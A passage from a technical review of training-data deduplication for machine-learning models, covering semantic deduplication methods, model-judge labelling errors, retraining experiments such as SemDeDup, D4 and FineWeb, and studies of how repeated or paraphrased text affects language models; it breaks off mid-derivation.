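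The high false-positive share in the top band is surprising, since pairs above 0.99 should be the safest. Exact hashing and MinHash had already removed most of the obvious copies, which likely left an unusually large proportion of templated pages with different details among the very high-scoring pairs. The same embedding model would probably show a lower false-positive share on a corpus that still contained those copies. The small rise from 34.8% to 37.5% may also be noise, which we can't check because the paper doesn't give the number of labelled pairs.

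### How the voting works

Under the voting rule, each match adds between two and eight points to a document's score, depending on similarity. The algorithm deletes a document once its score reaches ten. Two matches at 0.95 or above are enough, as are five matches between 0.90 and 0.92.

A single match always adds fewer than the ten points needed for removal, so when a document has one duplicate and no other close neighbours, both copies are kept, even at a similarity of 0.999. In larger groups, the rule tends to leave two copies. Suppose five pages all score above 0.99 with one another and the algorithm processes them in separate batches. The first page adds eight points to each of the others. The second is kept with eight points and adds another eight to the remaining three, which are removed because they now have 16.

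The published pseudocode also has a strict threshold for documents in the same batch, but the paper doesn't state its value. As printed, this step stops the later document from voting but does not mark it as a duplicate. The pseudocode also lets documents in the same batch vote against each other, so three pages with similarities of 0.97 would each receive 12 points. The algorithm would then delete all three, unless the strict threshold were low enough to stop some of them from voting. The team's working code may handle these cases differently.

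Voting reduced the false-positive share in every band, but 22% to 44% of the matches were still wrong. Li and colleagues argue that errors become exponentially less likely as the number of independent matches grows. If errors were independent, two matches from the top band would both be wrong only 14% of the time (0.375²), but the false-positive share after voting was 28%. The two numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, but templates would explain such a gap, because a page that falsely matches one page from its template is likely to match hundreds of others.

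The rule therefore suits a corpus whose main problem is huge groups of pages with nothing new in them. It does little to protect a page that differs from its many close neighbours in one important way, such as the tax calculator for a particular state.

### A judge for programming problems

For each test problem, Spiesberger and colleagues took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each pair of test problem and candidate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash had labelled as duplicates. Above a similarity of 0.8, between 60% and 85% of pairs were duplicates. The range is wide partly because few pairs scored that high.

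Unlike Li and colleagues, the team reported how a model judge compared with human labels, using 190 pairs from CodeForces, a benchmark of competition problems, and MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks.

- The judge counted at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled as the same task as duplicates.
- When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, the judge missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.
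- It wrongly counted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

The 30.4% is 7 of 23 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 51%. The validation shows that the judge misses many of the harder duplicates, but 23 pairs are too few to estimate the share precisely.

At first sight, the two studies contradict each other. At a similarity of 0.91, most pairs are duplicates in one and only about 15% are in the other. But they differ in almost every respect:

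| | Li and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | web pages left after MinHash | training examples and programming problems |
| What counts as a duplicate | a redundant page | an example that teaches enough to solve the test problem |
| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma-300m | llama-embed-nemotron-8B |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash, then Gemini 3 Pro |
| Reported check against human labels | none | 190 pairs |
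| Share of duplicates | 15% at 0.90–0.92, 62.5% at 0.99–1.00 | 60–85% above 0.8 |

The definition alone could account for much of the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted samples of their confirmed duplicates by type. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problem statements were different but the same algorithm solved both. Someone removing repeated text would probably keep most of these pairs. If 70% of the pairs in a band are duplicates under the broad definition, and 63% of those share only an algorithm, a narrower definition that excludes them would count only 26% of the band as duplicates. The real effect at high similarity is probably smaller, because near-verbatim copies should be more common there.

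The embedding model also changes the curve, because different models give the same pair different scores. Separating the two effects would require labelling one set of pairs under both definitions and scoring it with both models. Neither study did this, so another project can't take its threshold from either curve.

### Disagreement between people

Two careful people can label the same pair differently. Silcock and colleagues had more than one annotator label 8,512 pairs, and the labels agreed 98.1% of the time. Annotators can agree often by chance when one label is much more common than the other, so the paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.909, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. From these two figures, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 79% of the pairs.

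That result depended on a detailed definition and trained annotators, who still disagreed on about 2% of pairs. An estimated false-positive share of 1% could therefore be mostly labelling errors.

Disagreement about templates often comes instead from an incomplete definition of a duplicate. If one person counts two tax calculators with different rates as duplicates and another doesn't, both may be applying the definition correctly. Collecting more labels won't resolve this. The project has to decide whether it needs the tax rates, add that decision to the definition, and relabel those pairs.

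### Biases of model judges

Language models make it affordable to label thousands of pairs, but their raw results are biased unless the judge is perfect or its errors happen to cancel out. The size of the bias depends on sensitivity, the share of true duplicates that the judge recognises, and specificity, the share of non-duplicates that it rejects. If people label a sample of the same pairs, they can estimate both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

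true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge labels 60% of the pairs in a band as duplicates, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a duplicate share of 0.55/0.75, or 73%. The false-positive share is then 27%, compared with 40% from the raw labels.

The correction is unreliable for a weak judge because the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.65, the denominator is 0.30, and an error of three percentage points in the raw share shifts the corrected share by ten points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against assuming that a judge is equally accurate across material. When one judge graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. This suggests checking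 a deduplication judge by hand in each band and template group, because a judge that does well on news articles may overlook a changed number in a templated page.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran their judge model ten times on each pair in the validation set and found substantial to almost perfect consistency. That doesn't show its judgements were correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Their second judge was not fully independent, because its prompt included the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that it might be wrong.

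The prompt's wording also matters because it sets the definition that the judge applies. Under the second judge's prompt, a training problem only had to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem to count as a duplicate, which is looser than the team's own definition.

CuraWeb has no human labels, so its false-positive shares could be too high or too low. Suppose GPT-4o missed 30% of the true duplicates but never called a distinct pair a duplicate. The false-positive share for single matches would then be 11% in the top band instead of 37.5%, and 79% in the bottom band instead of 85%. If a wrong deletion were as bad as a missed duplicate, this correction would move the cut only from 0.96 to 0.95. If it were twice as bad, deletion would be justified at a cut of 0.96 after the correction, but not in any band using the raw labels.

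## Experiments that remove duplicates and retrain

Labelled pairs show how often a filter deletes the wrong text, but not how much the deletions affect a model. To measure that, researchers deduplicate a dataset, train a model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on other data.

### What each comparison can show

Suppose a collection has 100 million documents and deduplication removes half of them. Researchers can then choose between four comparisons. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

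| Deduplicated half compared with | Documents each model processes | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A random half, same number of epochs | 50 million each | The deletions were better than chance |
| The full collection, same number of epochs | 50 million against 100 million | The deleted half wasn't worth its computation |
| The full collection, same computation | 100 million each | Repeating the deduplicated half is at least as good as reading everything once |
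| A random half of the same size, both drawn from a source too large to use in full | 50 million each | The method picks a better training set from a large source |

Beating a random subset is the easiest test. A filter that deletes useful documents can still pass it if random deletion loses more of them. Matching the full collection after the same number of epochs is harder, because the deduplicated model gets only half as much training. But if that model does worse, the result doesn't show whether it lacked documents or training steps.

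Using equal computation removes that ambiguity, but the deduplicated model then sees each document twice, and repetition has its own effects. The last comparison uses the same two training sets as the first, but it applies to developers who have more text than they can train on and have to leave half of it out anyway. It doesn't show whether someone with a small collection should delete part of it.

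### SemDeDup on images

Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models for 32 epochs each on all of LAION-440M and on deduplicated and random subsets of it. They tested the models, without further training, on 24 datasets, including ImageNet. They used six more datasets, with material such as sketches, to measure out-of-distribution performance, or how well a model handles images unlike those it was trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

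| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 24 datasets | Out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 68.74 | 54.12 | 55.94 |
| Deduplicated, 80% kept | 68.80 | 55.41 | 55.79 |
| Deduplicated, 72% kept | 68.93 | 55.43 | 56.16 |
| Deduplicated, 63% kept | 68.66 | 55.66 | 56.08 |
| Deduplicated, 50% kept | 68.27 | 52.44 | 55.87 |
| Deduplicated, 40% kept | 66.90 | 52.91 | 55.21 |
| Deduplicated, 20% kept | 60.24 | 49.40 | 51.16 |
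| Random, 80% kept | 68.29 | 53.77 | 55.12 |
| Random, 60% kept | 66.12 | 52.56 | 53.35 |
| Random, 40% kept | 64.82 | 51.21 | 51.67 |
| Random, 20% kept | 58.86 | 47.73 | 46.26 |

The model trained on the 63% of images left after deduplication nearly matched the full-data model on ImageNet, with 37% fewer training steps. A model trained on a random 60% of the images lost 2.6 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on the out-of-distribution average. This is good evidence that many of the deleted images were redundant for this purpose.

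The evidence that deduplication improved the model is weaker. The 24-dataset average rose by 1.54 points, but about two fifths of that gain came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the score rose from 33.23% to 48.55%. Without MNIST the average gain is 0.94 points. MNIST scores were erratic. The model trained on a deduplicated 20% of the data scored 44.29%, well above the full model, while the one trained on 50% scored 22.93%. Across all 30 datasets, the 63% model beat the full one on 19, and a fair coin would give at least that many heads in 30 tosses about 10% of the time.

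It is also unclear whether halving the data raised or lowered the average score. The half-data model's scores on the individual datasets average 52.44, which is 1.68 points below the full model. But a summary table in the same paper gives 54.59 for what appears to be the same half-data model, which is 0.47 points above the full model.

Abbas and colleagues also trained on the deduplicated half for longer. ImageNet accuracy was 68.33% with 62.5% of the full model's training steps, 69.21% with 75%, and 68.92% with the same number of steps. The drop after 75% means either that the extra passes had begun to do harm or that differences of about 0.3 points are noise. Either way, the advantage of 0.18 points over the full model at equal computation is too small to show that the smaller dataset was better, but the result does show that the deleted half contributed very little to ImageNet accuracy.

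LAION-440M had already been through several filters, so the team repeated the test on 233 million images that had not. Deduplicating these to 55% of the original number gave an ImageNet accuracy of 63.61%, compared with 64.62% for the full set and 61.3% for a random subset. Deduplication therefore avoided about 70% of the loss from random deletion but still lowered accuracy by one percentage point. This collection was about half the size of LAION-440M, and deduplication left only 128 million images.

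### SemDeDup on C4

For text, Abbas and colleagues trained small language models on parts of C4 and measured perplexity, which is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows averages over three training runs of a model with 125 million parameters, each with a single pass through its data.

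| Training data | C4 | OPT's validation texts | Task prompts with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 38.95 | 47.13 | 29.60 |
| 4% removed by MinHash-based method | 39.46 | 47.33 | 29.79 |
| 4% removed by SemDeDup | 39.35 | 47.18 | 29.69 |
| 4% removed at random | 39.51 | 47.75 | 29.95 |
| 20% removed by SemDeDup | 41.98 | 49.04 | 30.98 |
| 20% removed at random | 42.16 | 50.66 | 31.65 |

SemDeDup and the MinHash-based method of Lee and colleagues give nearly equal results when they remove 4% of the data. The gaps between them are no larger than the variation between runs, and removing so little data leaves little room for a difference.

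With 20% of the data removed, SemDeDup clearly beats random deletion on two of the three validation sets. It avoids 46% of the perplexity increase caused by random deletion on OPT's validation texts and 33% on the task prompts, but only 6% on C4. The full dataset gives the best perplexity on all three. Abbas and colleagues write that SemDeDup matches the MinHash-based baseline while keeping only 80% of the data, but its perplexity is higher than the baseline's on OPT's texts (49.04 against 47.33) and on the prompts (30.98 against 29.79).

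Further training on the smaller datasets closed the gap. With 80% of the data, the model matched the task-prompt perplexity of the model trained on all the data after 95% of the computation, or about 1.2 passes through the reduced set. Heavier pruning saved more computation, and Abbas and colleagues put the overall saving at 10% to 15%. The saving was smaller than on LAION, probably because repeated three-sentence passages had already been removed from C4.

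The results for a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, are mixed. With 4% of the data removed, SemDeDup had the lowest perplexity on OPT's texts (54.88, against 55.69 for the full data) and on the task prompts (33.83 against 34.04). On C4, it did worse than random deletion (46.56 against 46.15). These are single runs, and the larger model had higher perplexity than the small one on every validation set, so something limited its training. The team had cut the larger model's learning rate to keep training stable. These results are weak evidence of how the method works at scale.

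### D4: choosing from a larger source

In the C4 tests, deduplication left the model with less text. Tirumala and colleagues instead fixed the number of training tokens and enlarged the source. In their main setting, D4 selects a quarter of the documents in three steps:

1. SemDeDup reduces the source to 75%.
2. K-means clusters the remaining documents again.
3. Within the new clusters, D4 deletes the documents closest to the centroids until a third of them are left.

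D4's last step removes typical documents whether or not they have duplicates, so the method does more than deduplicate. The team stopped SemDeDup at 75% because more aggressive settings generally also removed documents that were neither templates nor semantic duplicates.

Tirumala and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens chosen by D4. It needed about 20% fewer updates to reach the final perplexity of a model trained on random documents, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2% higher at the end of training. The shorter training saved 4,300 GPU-hours, or 3,412 after subtracting the 888 used to compute the embeddings. They trained only one pair of models at this size, but smaller models, each trained three times, also learned faster from D4's selection.

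SemDeDup alone also improved on random selection in tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, though by less than D4. MinHash had already deduplicated the source data, so this gain was additional. However, the team used default MinHash settings and suspects that more aggressive ones would have removed more templates and made SemDeDup less necessary.

Removing templates also helps the last step of D4. When almost all the pages in a cluster come from one template, distance from the centroid is a poor measure of how typical a page is of its topic. When the researchers reused the old clusters instead of clustering a second time, perplexity got worse on all three groups of validation texts.

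Another experiment tested repetition. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens in total, either all different or in two passes over 20 billion:

| Training data | Perplexity on non-web texts | Perplexity on task prompts with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents, one pass | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| Random documents, two passes over half as many | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| D4's selection, two passes over half as many | 16.10 | 13.85 |

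With equal computation, two passes over documents chosen by D4 beat one pass over the full dataset by a margin much larger than the variation between runs. Repeating a random half of the data did slightly worse than one pass over all of it.

On web text, D4 did worse than random selection. Tirumala and colleagues traced this to validation pages with close neighbours in the training data. These pages had been the easiest to predict before selection, and their perplexity rose the most afterwards. One explanation is that near-duplicates in the training data had made the original perplexity misleadingly low. Another is that the model got worse at common kinds of web page. The first fits better with the team's finding that models with lower perplexity on web text tended to be slightly less accurate on language tasks. That explanation could also account for why SemDeDup had almost no advantage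 over random deletion on C4's own validation set.

### Later tests on text

In a less favourable test, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared SemDeDup with several ways of filtering documents by quality in *DataComp-LM*, using web text that had already gone through rule-based filters and MinHash. Amro Abbas, first author of *SemDeDup*, was a co-author. The team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for 28.8 billion tokens on each method's output. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

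| Method | 22 core tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| SemDeDup, 25% removed | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on document embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Language model asked to rate each document | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Keeping text that a small model finds predictable | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| fastText classifier trained on instructions and explanations | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The model trained on data filtered with SemDeDup scored 0.4 points lower on the core tasks than the one trained without further filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues concluded that SemDeDup harmed the model, but elsewhere in the study they treat a one-point difference between two deduplication methods as within normal variation. It is safer to conclude that SemDeDup brought no measurable benefit here.

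They suspect their embedding model, BGE-base, but didn't test others because of the cost. The fixed 25% target may also be a cause, since fewer than 25% of the documents may have been duplicates after MinHash. Tirumala and colleagues also removed 25% after MinHash and did see a benefit, but their MinHash step may have left more templates behind.

fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, had a strong result, but it can't replace deduplication. It removes poor pages, which SemDeDup doesn't try to do, but it would keep every copy of a good page.

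Methods that match wording did help in a separate test by the same team. Training on text without deduplication gave a score of 24.7 on the core tasks. Removing exact copies raised it to 26.0, MinHash raised it to 25.6, and deleting passages that occur more than once anywhere in the collection raised it to 26.6. Exact matching and MinHash together gave only 25.0, less than either alone, which again suggests a lot of noise in the scores. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a similar pattern in small-scale tests, where MinHash alone did not perform as well as removing repeated passages. Semantic deduplication has less to add if these methods, which take less compute, already capture most of the benefit.

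Two more recent projects report gains from pipelines that include semantic deduplication. For *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon continued training RoBERTa, an older model for analysing text, on web pages about manufacturing. They trained one version on about 21 million documents and another on the 4.5 million that remained after MinHash and SemDeDup. The deduplicated version took 33% less time to train. Its average score rose from 82.45 to 82.63 on six tasks that involve finding technical terms, and from 84.85 to 85.03 on three classification tasks.

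These improvements are tiny, but removing about 80% of the documents did no visible harm. This is partly because Armingaud and Besançon started from FineWeb, which combines many snapshots of the web and deduplicates each one separately, so the same page can appear many times. They applied MinHash and SemDeDup together, and MinHash alone might have achieved most of the reduction.

The results from CuraWeb are harder to attribute to deduplication. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models and report an average gain of 1.8% over models trained on other web collections. That gain comes from the whole pipeline, which also has looser rules for technical pages, several quality scores and a sampling method that favours the best documents. Their voting rule also lowered the share of false positives, but that doesn't show how much the rule improves a trained model.

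### FineWeb's experience with global deduplication

The strongest evidence against removing as many duplicates as possible comes from an experiment with MinHash, a method that matches wording. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) took 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and first ran MinHash across all of them together, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. But a model trained on a sample of the remaining data was barely better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

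To find out why, the team trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that global deduplication had kept, and the other used text it had deleted, after the team removed repeats within that text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. On inspection, the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 96 snapshots has the same 900 good pages, plus 100 junk pages that appear in no other snapshot. Global deduplication correctly reduces the good pages to one copy each, but it keeps all 9,600 junk pages. Junk rises from 10% of the collection to 91%, which makes the training data much worse.

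Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This kept 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong dataset at the time. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

The final DataComp-LM dataset also retains many duplicates. Li, Fang and colleagues split the data into 100 parts and deduplicated each part separately, so they never compared documents in different parts. A MinHash search across the finished dataset would have removed 85% of its 3.2 billion documents, yet models trained on it did very well for their time. This makes it doubtful that every duplicate is a problem, but showing that the remaining duplicates were harmless would require also training a model on the 15% of documents that the search would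 have kept.

Semantic deduplication could worsen the problem that Penedo and colleagues found. People tend to summarise and rewrite good articles as well as copy them, while a random list of keywords may have no close neighbour. By default, SemDeDup keeps the less typical member of each pair, which adds to the risk. Filtering for quality first would reduce it.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

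If good pages tend to have copies, the number of copies is useful information that ordinary deduplication discards. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection covering more than 1,000 languages, uses this information in a method called rehydration. The developers deduplicate each language with MinHash, keeping one page from each group of duplicates and recording the group's size. They then repeat some pages in the training data, using weights based on that size.

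In French, the project's quality filters removed an above-average share of the pages with no duplicates and of the pages with the most. They removed pages with an intermediate number of copies least often. The curve of quality against number of copies had a similar shape in most of the languages the developers checked, although its position shifted with the size of the collection.

Rehydration sets the weights from these removal rates. Pages in the group-size class with the lowest rate appear ten times, pages in any class with a rate above the overall rate appear once, and pages in the classes in between get intermediate weights. Suppose the filters remove 40% of all pages but only 20% of those in the class with the lowest rate. A class with a removal rate of 30% is halfway between the two, so its weight is 5.5.

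In tests on nine languages, deduplication usually improved the models, but the gain varied widely and had no clear link to how much text a language had. Rehydration generally improved them further, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little. An earlier scheme by other researchers gave its highest weight, also ten, to pages with more than 1,000 duplicates. The FineWeb2 developers argue against this because such pages are often low quality.

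This approach still uses deduplication, which lets the developer choose how many times each text appears, so a placeholder page with 300,000 copies and a good article with 50 no longer appear in that proportion. This could also work with embeddings if SemDeDup recorded the size of each group before deleting anything. False matches would then affect the weights too, because tax calculators for different places would be counted as one popular page.

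A developer could also add rephrased versions of valuable pages instead of exact repeats. SemDeDup would probably delete many of these as duplicates, so the developer would have to add them after semantic deduplication or exempt them from the filter.

### Losses that averages can hide

Deduplication can affect some material more than the rest even when the average score doesn't change. When Abbas and colleagues kept 63% of LAION, accuracy on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, fell from 57.93% to 51.49%, while the average over the 24 datasets rose. The drop may be chance, since accuracy was 57.56% when they kept only 40% of the data. But single runs that vary this much can't rule out real losses on particular subjects.

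Deduplication could also leave some groups of people less well represented. Suppose a dataset has 900 photographs of doctors from one ethnic group and 100 of doctors from another. If the embedding model was trained on fewer images of people from the smaller group, it may place their photographs closer together than it should. If SemDeDup then deletes 30% of the larger group's photographs and 60% of the smaller group's, 630 and 40 remain, and the smaller group's share falls from 10% to 6%. Its share can instead rise if the larger group's photographs are more repetitive. ImageNet accuracy probably wouldn't reveal either change.

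Before training, developers can check for uneven losses by comparing the share of examples that survives in each group, language or subject. In CuraWeb, such a comparison revealed a disproportionate loss of technical documents. If a group has a lower share, developers can inspect a sample of its deleted examples to see whether it had more duplicates or more false matches.

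## Experiments that add repeats and paraphrases

Deleting suspected duplicates changes several things at once. The filter removes some distinct texts by mistake and misses some duplicates, and the deleted pages may be better or worse than average, as they were in the FineWeb experiments. If the retrained model improves, it is hard to tell which change caused it. Researchers can avoid this by starting with data that has few duplicates and adding copies themselves. They then know which texts repeat and how often. If they choose those texts at random, repetition is also unrelated to quality.

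When the amount of training is fixed, every added copy takes the place of a new text, so a worse result could come from the repetition or from the missing text. The most careful experiments therefore fix the share of training that goes to repeats and vary only how many different texts make up that share.

### Early results from 2022

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of text repeated many times. For example, the pool could be 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

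Repeating a large pool of data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny pool very often. The damage was greatest between these extremes. When 0.1% of the training data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters had about the same loss on new text as a model half its size trained without repeats.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model gives up general ability to make room for memorised text. They offer a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated 10% uses up half of the larger model, its average training loss is

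0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98.

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on everything else. The calculation shows that this trade would be a net gain, but not that memorising the pool takes up half the model. Such a large share would fit the pattern of damage, because a model can't memorise a huge pool that it sees only twice, and a tiny pool takes up little room.

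Repetition particularly harmed models' ability to copy earlier text, which they use when a name recurs within a passage. The team tested this with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful repeat count, models performed on this test like models a third of their size, while their general loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. In one very small model, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" late in the passage fell from over 97% to under 4%.

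All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more training tokens per parameter than the large ones. The results are therefore hard to apply to models whose training data grow with their size.

### Repeats with a fixed training budget

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training budgets that depend on model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on already deduplicated educational web pages. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and other runs used from a quarter of that to four times as much. Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the tokens. The team set aside about 150 million tokens for evaluation before choosing any documents to repeat.

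Loss again peaked at a middle repeat count. At the peak, it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The worst count fell as models grew:

| Model | Worst repeat count | Size of the repeated pool |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million parameters | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens |

The 3% increase in loss corresponds to wasting about 33% of the computation. The waste is this large because extra computation can only reduce the part of the loss above a floor, which the team estimated at 2.365. By their fitted curve, a 344-million-parameter model trained without repeats should be about 0.56 above that floor, while the worst repeated run was about 0.65 above it. Training without repeats would have reached the same loss as that run with about two thirds of the computation. For the smallest model, the worst case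 wasted 19%.

These percentages are less certain than the peak, because the team fitted a curve with three free parameters to only six runs. They also trained only one model for each combination of settings.

The design also separates the effect of repetition from that of dataset size. In the worst run of the 344-million-parameter model, the repeated pool was less than 0.1% of the training tokens, so distinct text made up about 90% of the total. That share was nearly the same at much higher repeat counts, where the damage was usually smaller, so the amount of distinct text can't explain the difference. Losing 10% of the distinct text also seems too small a change to waste a third of the computation.

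Extrapolating to larger models is risky. The fitted trend gives a worst repeat count of about eight for a model with seven billion parameters, and an impossible count of less than one for models with more than about 60 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a sign that memorisation capacity grows quickly, not as an exact forecast. In their fit, the most harmful pool grows much faster than the number of training tokens but slightly more slowly than compute, although they describe the growth as faster than compute.

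The result can be reconciled with FineWeb's experience, where removing groups of fewer than about 100 copies may have done harm. The frequently copied pages in FineWeb tended to be better than the rest, while Chudnovsky and colleagues chose their repeated documents at random. Repetition could be harmful in both cases if the benefit of good pages sometimes outweighs that harm. Few corpora would have all their repeated documents at the most harmful number of copies, because real duplicates come in groups of many sizes.

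The harm may also depend on what kind of text repeats. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes runs that keep the share of training tokens from a high-quality domain constant but replace new text from that domain with repeats. Loss rose on held-out text from the same domain but changed little on scientific papers and news. Hernandez and colleagues drew their repeated text and most of their test text from the same mixture, so their main results can't separate the effect on text from the repeated domain from the effect on other text.

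### A regression with the same peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In their setup, the true value depends on many inputs, but the model is given only m of them, and the rest act like noise. This noise mostly averages out over enough different examples, but copies of one example all carry the same noise and so reinforce it.

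Suppose there are n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. Let U and D be the matrices that summarise the visible inputs of these two groups, and let h be the variance that the hidden inputs contribute to the answer. The expected error on new data is

h × [1 + tr(A⁻¹BA⁻¹)], where A = U + rD and B = U + r²D.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If all n + rd rows were different examples, B would equal A, and the trace would reduce to tr(A⁻¹). The r² is therefore the effect of duplication itself, after accounting for the number of rows.

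A numerical case shows where the peak comes from. Take 10,000 rows and 100 visible inputs, with repeats filling 1,000 of the rows. The extra error is approximately:

| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Extra error, as a multiple of h |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.010 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

When 500 examples are repeated, their noise still averages out. When ten are repeated, the model fits the noise in each of them. When only one is repeated, the model fits that example's noise even more closely, but the error affects only one of the 100 directions in which the predictions can vary.

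In simulations, the most harmful pool size increased as the learner saw more inputs, much as it did for larger language models. A peak therefore doesn't require anything specific to language models, though language models may have one for a different reason.

### Do paraphrases act like copies?

The repeats in all these experiments were word-for-word copies, which exact hashing would catch. Semantic deduplication matters more if training on paraphrases or translations has the same effect as training on exact copies.

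In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan and colleagues tested this with gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two texts have similar gradients, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of the first. The team altered 1,000 web documents by replacing 5% of the characters, dropping 5% of the words, capitalising every other character, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. They then used cosine similarity to compare each document's gradient with those of its altered versions.

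In weak models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English document. These models' gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated documents were. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps.

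This is good evidence that stronger models respond more to meaning, but the comparison was only with unrelated documents. Two flight advertisements for different routes would probably also be closer to each other than to an unrelated document. The experiment did not include pairs that share a template but differ in one important fact, so it doesn't show whether gradients would separate such pairs from true duplicates.

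*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) directly compared repeated copies with paraphrases. Performance improved for about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. This benefit appeared only in models with at least seven billion parameters, and paraphrasing was slightly harmful at one billion. Gradient alignment alone would suggest that the benefit shrinks as models get stronger, since a stronger model should treat a paraphrase more like a copy.

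The advantage of paraphrases also depended on batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. With 256 examples per batch, exact repeats did nearly as well on inference tasks, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting. At that size, paraphrases did worse than exact repeats for learning facts. A paraphrase can therefore be redundant or useful depending on the training set-up as well as the text.

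### Training on a limited pool

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on pools of 100,000 to 100 million distinct documents. They drew documents at random and put each one back after use, so small pools produced many repeats. For comparison, they trained other models on text with almost no repeats. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of training tokens grew with model size.

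The smallest models did about as well with a small pool of text as with a nearly unlimited supply, but the larger the model, the more the small pool hurt its performance. A developer who tested a limited dataset on small models would therefore underestimate how much it would hurt a larger final model.

These runs used exact repeats as a proxy for semantic duplicates because the team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates reliably. The team describes this proxy as a worst case. The runs show what happens if models treat semantic duplicates exactly like copies, but they don't test whether models do so.

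The larger models also saw each document more often. At 20 tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest model would see each document in a pool of 100,000 about seven times, and the largest about 69 times. The growing loss could come from the extra repeats, the larger model's greater ability to memorise, or both.

Kazdan and colleagues fitted a formula that uses compute and pool size to predict the extra loss, with an average error of 0.77% in the predicted loss. A simpler version that used only the ratio of training documents to pool size could badly underestimate the loss for the smallest pool. They take this as support for their view that stronger models recognise more duplicates by meaning. But these runs repeated exact copies, which are duplicates for a model of any strength, so they can't provide much evidence about duplicates in meaning.

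### Effective sample size

The same paper estimates how many independent documents a repetitive collection is equivalent to. Suppose a model trains on n texts, each with one of K equally common meanings. Subtracting the average gradient of all texts from each text's gradient leaves the part specific to that text. Let σ² be the average squared length of this part.

We assume that the average product of these parts is ρσ² for two different texts with the same meaning, and 0 for texts with different meanings. Here ρ is 0 if the model treats the paraphrases as unrelated and 1 if it treats them as copies.

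The squared length of the average over all n texts is the sum of all n² products, divided by n²:

- The n products of a text with itself contribute σ² each.
- The other n(n − 1) products contribute ρσ²/K each on average, because two texts share a meaning with probability 1/K.

The result is

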